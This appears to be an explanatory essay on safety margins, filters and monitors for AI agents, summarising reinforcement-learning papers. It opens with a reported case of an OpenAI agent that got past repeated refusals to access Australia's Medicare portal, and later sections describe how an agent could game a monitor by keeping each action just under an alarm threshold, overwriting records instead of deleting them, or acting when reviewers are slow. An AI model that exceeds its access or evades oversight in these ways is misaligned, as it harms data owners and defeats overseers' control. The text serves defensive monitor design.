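OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the access and almost four more to report it, 84 days in all. The review that uncovered it resulted partly from the Hugging Face breach, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged that the government's own systems had not detected the access (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

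The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. If the agent had copied such records, faster notification could have helped the agency warn patients and close the security gap, but it could not have undone the disclosure.

Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent before it found a way around the blocks. A monitor can count refused requests to get a gradual measure of risk, even when the harm happens in one step. Suppose an agent makes one attempt every 30 seconds and gets through on the 40th. An alarm at the fifth refusal gives 17.5 minutes of lead time, just enough for a 15-minute response. Capping attempts at one a minute would double the lead time to 35 minutes.

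## What a wider margin costs and how the constrained system adapts

Capping an agent's access attempts at one a minute gives the monitor more time, but it also delays programs that have a good reason to make many attempts. Safety margins usually slow legitimate work in this way. The mobile robot needs two seconds to stop, so it may travel at only 0.75 metres per second and takes two minutes to make a 90-metre delivery. If it could stop within one second, it could travel twice as fast and finish in one minute.

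Uncertainty about how much time is needed makes the delivery slower. If the designer can't verify that two seconds is enough and allows four, the delivery takes four minutes instead of two. If two seconds is enough, the extra two minutes don't improve safety.

### Strict and lenient thresholds

Zuo and He analyse the downside of a wider margin for a learner that has to estimate its threshold from noisy samples. The policy's expected safety score has to reach the threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter. The algorithm estimates the threshold and a margin of error. Its pessimistic version adds the margin to the estimate, and its optimistic version subtracts it.

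Suppose the estimated threshold is 10 and the margin is 2. The pessimistic version requires a score of at least 12, and the optimistic version requires only 8. If the true threshold is 10, the pessimistic version rejects safe policies that score 11, and the optimistic version accepts unsafe ones that score 9. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so collecting four times as many halves it to 1.

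Zuo and He track two totals over T training episodes. *Reward regret* is the reward lost compared with the best policy that meets the true threshold, and *constraint violation* is how far the learner's policies fall short of that threshold. They prove that in both versions, with high probability, neither total grows faster than roughly √T. With four times as many episodes, the bound on each total roughly doubles, so the bound on the average per episode roughly halves.

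They conclude that pessimistic thresholds cause fewer violations but lose more reward. Their formulas support the claim about reward better than the claim about violations. One term in the bound on lost reward is larger in the pessimistic version by a factor of √(SA/w), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and w the share of past episodes used for the estimate. With ten states, ten actions and the full history (w = 1), the factor is 10.

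In the violation bounds, the terms that come from estimating the thresholds are larger for the pessimistic version. With four constraints in the same example, they add up to 40 units, compared with 24 for the optimistic version. These are upper bounds with constants left out, so we can't tell from them which version violates its constraints more in practice. A stricter threshold rules out every policy that a looser one rules out, which is a good reason to expect fewer violations, but only experiments can show how many fewer.

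The violation total also lets safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. A policy that stays five points below the threshold in one episode and exceeds it by five in the next has a total of zero. Zuo and He suggest that users could choose a threshold between the two versions, although their proofs cover only the two extremes.

In the 2020 lava experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, the agent took a detour in every trial under the stricter critic threshold, 0.05. At 0.2, it took a short cut over a bridge, with a real risk of falling because random noise disturbed its movements. In another of their tasks, a simulated robot hand had to turn a cube. With the safety critic, it dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but it earned less reward than with ordinary learning without a critic.

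Caution did not always reduce reward. A simulated four-legged robot learned faster and more steadily with the critic, because without it the robot kept trying unsafe policies that ended its runs early.

### When a safety filter costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, proves that enforcing safety need not lower a policy's final performance. A safety filter checks each action before it runs and replaces unsafe ones. The paper's framework, the safety-critical Markov decision process, requires the probability of ever reaching a failure state to be exactly zero.

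The theorem requires a perfect filter, which leaves an action unchanged if it keeps the system inside the viability kernel and otherwise replaces it with one that does. The learner can therefore still follow any safe policy, but no unsafe one. It can treat the filter as part of its environment, where an unsafe action has the effect of its safe replacement. An algorithm that finds the best policy in an ordinary environment will then find the best safe policy in this one.

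The proof also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the environment and the filter don't change over time, and that every training episode starts in a state from which the system can stay safe. The same filter has to stay on after training.

The theorem's baseline is the best policy that never fails. Suppose crossing the lava bridge earns 100 points on average but sometimes ends in a fall, while the detour earns 80 and is always safe. A perfect filter leaves only the detour, which is no loss relative to this baseline because no completely safe policy can earn more than 80.

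Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car. One simulated each proposed action followed by a backup manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a safe stop. It prevented all violations in two tasks, with five training runs each. The other used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

With either filter, the car's final reward was at least as high as without one, but staying safe may have required giving up little reward in these tasks. In one, the car had to follow a circle that lay entirely inside the wall it was not allowed to cross. In the other, the shortest path to the goal often avoided the obstacles.

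This theorem is compatible with Zuo and He's result. Zuo and He count the reward lost during learning, while the threshold is still uncertain. Oh and colleagues assume the filter's boundary is already exact and consider only the performance that learning eventually reaches. In Zuo and He's analysis, too, the average loss per episode tends towards zero as the margin of error shrinks.

An external monitor with a delay usually performs worse than a perfect filter. For the car approaching a wall at 20 m/s, a one-second delay means the filter must intervene 60 m from the wall instead of 40 m. If the designer includes the delay in the model and builds the most permissive filter for it, learning can still find the best policy that is safe with that delay, but that policy may get less reward than the best one for a faster monitor. Adding another 10 m to allow for uncertainty in the delay may reduce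 the reward further, because the filter then also rejects some safe actions.

### Learning to rely on the monitor

A policy trained with a filter may not learn to be safe without it. In Oh and colleagues' setup, the learner receives the reward for the filter's substitute action, so the reward doesn't penalize proposing unsafe ones. For example, if the filter always brakes at the last moment, a delivery robot might learn to drive towards a shelf at full speed because that gets it there fastest, and it would hit the shelf if the filter were removed.

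Such reliance is risky even while the filter stays on. Suppose the filter fails once in 1,000 interventions. If the robot needs it 50 times a day, the filter fails about once every 20 days, compared with about once every 1,000 days if the robot normally brakes by itself and needs the filter once a day.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, the policy learns to avoid interventions. When the monitor intervenes, a backup policy brings the real system to safety, but in the learner's data the episode ends there with a reward of −1. The aim is a policy that stays safe after training without the monitor.

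The paper limits how much reward this can cost. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and apart from any error in the learning itself, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

2P / (1 − γ)

where P is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention. The highest possible total reward is 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most a share 2P of that maximum. If the monitor would interrupt the best policy with a probability of 5%, the loss is at most 10% of the maximum. At 50%, the bound guarantees nothing.

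In the experiments with the simulated two-legged runner, the choice of intervention rule affected how safe the policies were after training. A simple rule that predicted only the height of one body part after the next action prevented every violation in training, but the resulting policies were consistently unsafe without it. A rule that planned several steps ahead allowed a few violations in training, but its policies were consistently safe afterwards.

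The paper's likely explanation is that the simple rule blocked every action in some states. A policy can't avoid an intervention once it is in such a state, but entering the state may still be worthwhile if the reward on the way there outweighs the penalty. The monitor should therefore intervene only where the system still has an acceptable alternative. An external kill switch should likewise trigger while the policy still has an action that would have avoided the shutdown.

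Frequent interventions are also disruptive, because sudden braking can alarm people and strain a robot's joints, and restarting takes time. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) reports that a fixed penalty for each intervention was hard to tune. In one simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on the number of interventions. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent put avoiding interventions above everything else and performed much worse.

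An alternative is to check the agent's whole next move before it begins and change any move that might trigger an emergency stop. One method tries random replacements until one passes the check. The other looks for an acceptable position close to the one the agent was aiming for. The emergency stop remains active in case neither method works.

In a simulation of a robot arm working near a moving person, the arm originally made an emergency stop in 2.5% of steps. Each method reduced this to about 0.25%, or from ten stops to one over 400 steps. Random replacement did not reduce reward on this task, and the other method reduced it slightly. In the navigation tasks, random replacement was less effective because it often found no acceptable move.

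Fewer stops don't necessarily mean the policy has become safer, because both methods correct its moves from outside. Thumm and colleagues kept the emergency stop on for every agent in the robot-arm comparison. An engineer who plans to remove the monitor therefore has to test the policy without it, in simulation or with independent protection in place.

### Thresholds that drift toward the limit

People adapt to a monitor as well. When an alarm keeps sounding and nothing bad happens, the easiest remedy is to raise its threshold. Suppose the operator of the warehouse robot first sets the localisation alarm at 0.20 m, then raises it by 0.05 m every six months. The fourth increase takes it to 0.40 m, above the highest safe threshold of 0.36 m. If the error grows by 0.02 m a day, the alarm now gives five days of lead time for a seven-day repair, and the error could reach 0.54 m before the repair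 is finished.

If a fault that makes the error grow at the full rate occurs once every two years on average, any six-month period has a 78% chance of passing without one. Most increases will therefore seem harmless to the operator, even if they are unsafe. The alarm will also sound less often, which can look like an improvement.

The normal range can drift too. If dust slowly accumulates on the sensor and the operator recalculates the highest normal reading from recent data, the new reading includes the dust's effect. The operator may then raise the threshold to stay above it, although the harm limit hasn't changed.

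To prevent this, loosening a threshold should require more authority than tightening it. The person who accepts responsibility for the remaining risk should approve any increase, based on new evidence about the harm limit, the measurement error, the growth rate or the response time, and not on a quiet six months. The approver should also compare the new value with the original calculation, because each 0.05 m increase looks small when compared only with the previous value.

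Shift staff can have the authority to tighten a threshold, because they may need to act quickly. But a tighter threshold can produce so many flags that reviewers respond more slowly, so somebody should check its effect on the workload. Staff may also hesitate to tighten a threshold if they need higher-level approval to restore the old value. For temporary changes, an expiry date approved in advance removes the need for that second approval.

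### Systems that adapt to the monitor

A policy that loses reward for every alarm learns to avoid alarms, which prevents only the harm that the monitor detects. Suppose a company sets a limit of 1,000 lost records, and an alarm sounds when an agent deletes 50 within a minute. An agent that deletes 49 a minute never sets off the alarm but passes the limit after about 20 minutes. Training that rewards fast work and penalises alarms could produce this behaviour even if the agent has no harmful intention.

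A system that can model its monitor may more reliably keep each step just below the threshold while the harm adds up, because it can predict what the monitor measures. The threshold inequality can then fail in several ways.

The inequality applies only if the monitored quantity is the one that becomes harmful at x_lim. In the example, the harm depends on the total number of lost records, but the monitor counts deletions per minute, and staying below 50 a minute does not limit the total.

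It also assumes a fixed bound on the measurement error, whereas errors in a running total can add up. Suppose the cleaning robot's sensor can miss up to 0.4 units of wear per step. A robot that causes exactly 0.4 units per step wears through the paint after 625 steps with a recorded total of zero. If n is the number of steps so far and each can cause at most 1 unit of wear, the alarm threshold for a 20-step response is

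250 − 0.4n − 20

After 500 steps it is only 30, and after 575 steps there is no usable threshold. Somebody then has to inspect the paint itself.

Response times measured in ordinary tests may no longer apply either. If a system can predict when a reviewer's queue will be long, it can act at those times, so a delay that normally affects one case in 20 becomes typical. The engineer then has to use a proven maximum for H and enforce the rate bound from outside the system.

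Statistical alarms have a similar weakness because they assume that faulty readings follow a particular pattern. CUSUM, for example, never raises an alarm if each reading looks slightly more like normal behaviour than like the expected fault.

Small allowances for risk also add up. The advantage-based rule allows each action up to η more estimated risk than the backup's choice. Even with exact estimates, the paper's bound on total risk adds η/(1 − γ) to the backup policy's own risk. With γ = 0.99, an allowance of 0.001 per action can add ten percentage points to the total risk. At the runner's threshold of 0.2, the bound exceeds 100% for any discount factor above 0.8, so the evidence of safety at that threshold comes from the experiments.

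A cumulative limit fixes the mismatch between harm per step and total harm. If the alarm is set at 250 total deletions, the agent that deletes 49 records a minute triggers it after about five minutes. The agent can then delete another 735 records during a 15-minute response, for a total of about 985.

The counter that drops by 0.25 for every safe step works for a motor that cools, but paint wear is permanent and needs a total that never falls. A robot that touches the wall on every fifth step never takes the counter above 1, yet within about 1,250 steps it makes the 250 contacts that ruin the paint.

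A daily limit also lets losses build up, because a limit of 1,000 deletions a day allows 30,000 in 30 days. If the company can never restore the records, the limit has to cover the whole period in which losses add up.

A cumulative limit doesn't cover harm that the monitor doesn't measure. An agent that overwrites records with blanks instead of deleting them leaves the deletion count at zero. It could also stay within the limit but delete the most valuable records. Making deletions of valuable records count more toward the limit would help, as long as the designer knows which records those are.

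Random inspections can find some of the harm that the counter misses. Suppose an inspector compares the database with a backup after a randomly chosen 5% of jobs, and the agent can't predict which. If every job does some damage that the comparison would reveal, the chance that the damage goes undiscovered for 60 jobs is just under 5%. To keep losses over those 60 jobs within 1,000 records, the company would have to ensure that no job can damage more than 16 records.
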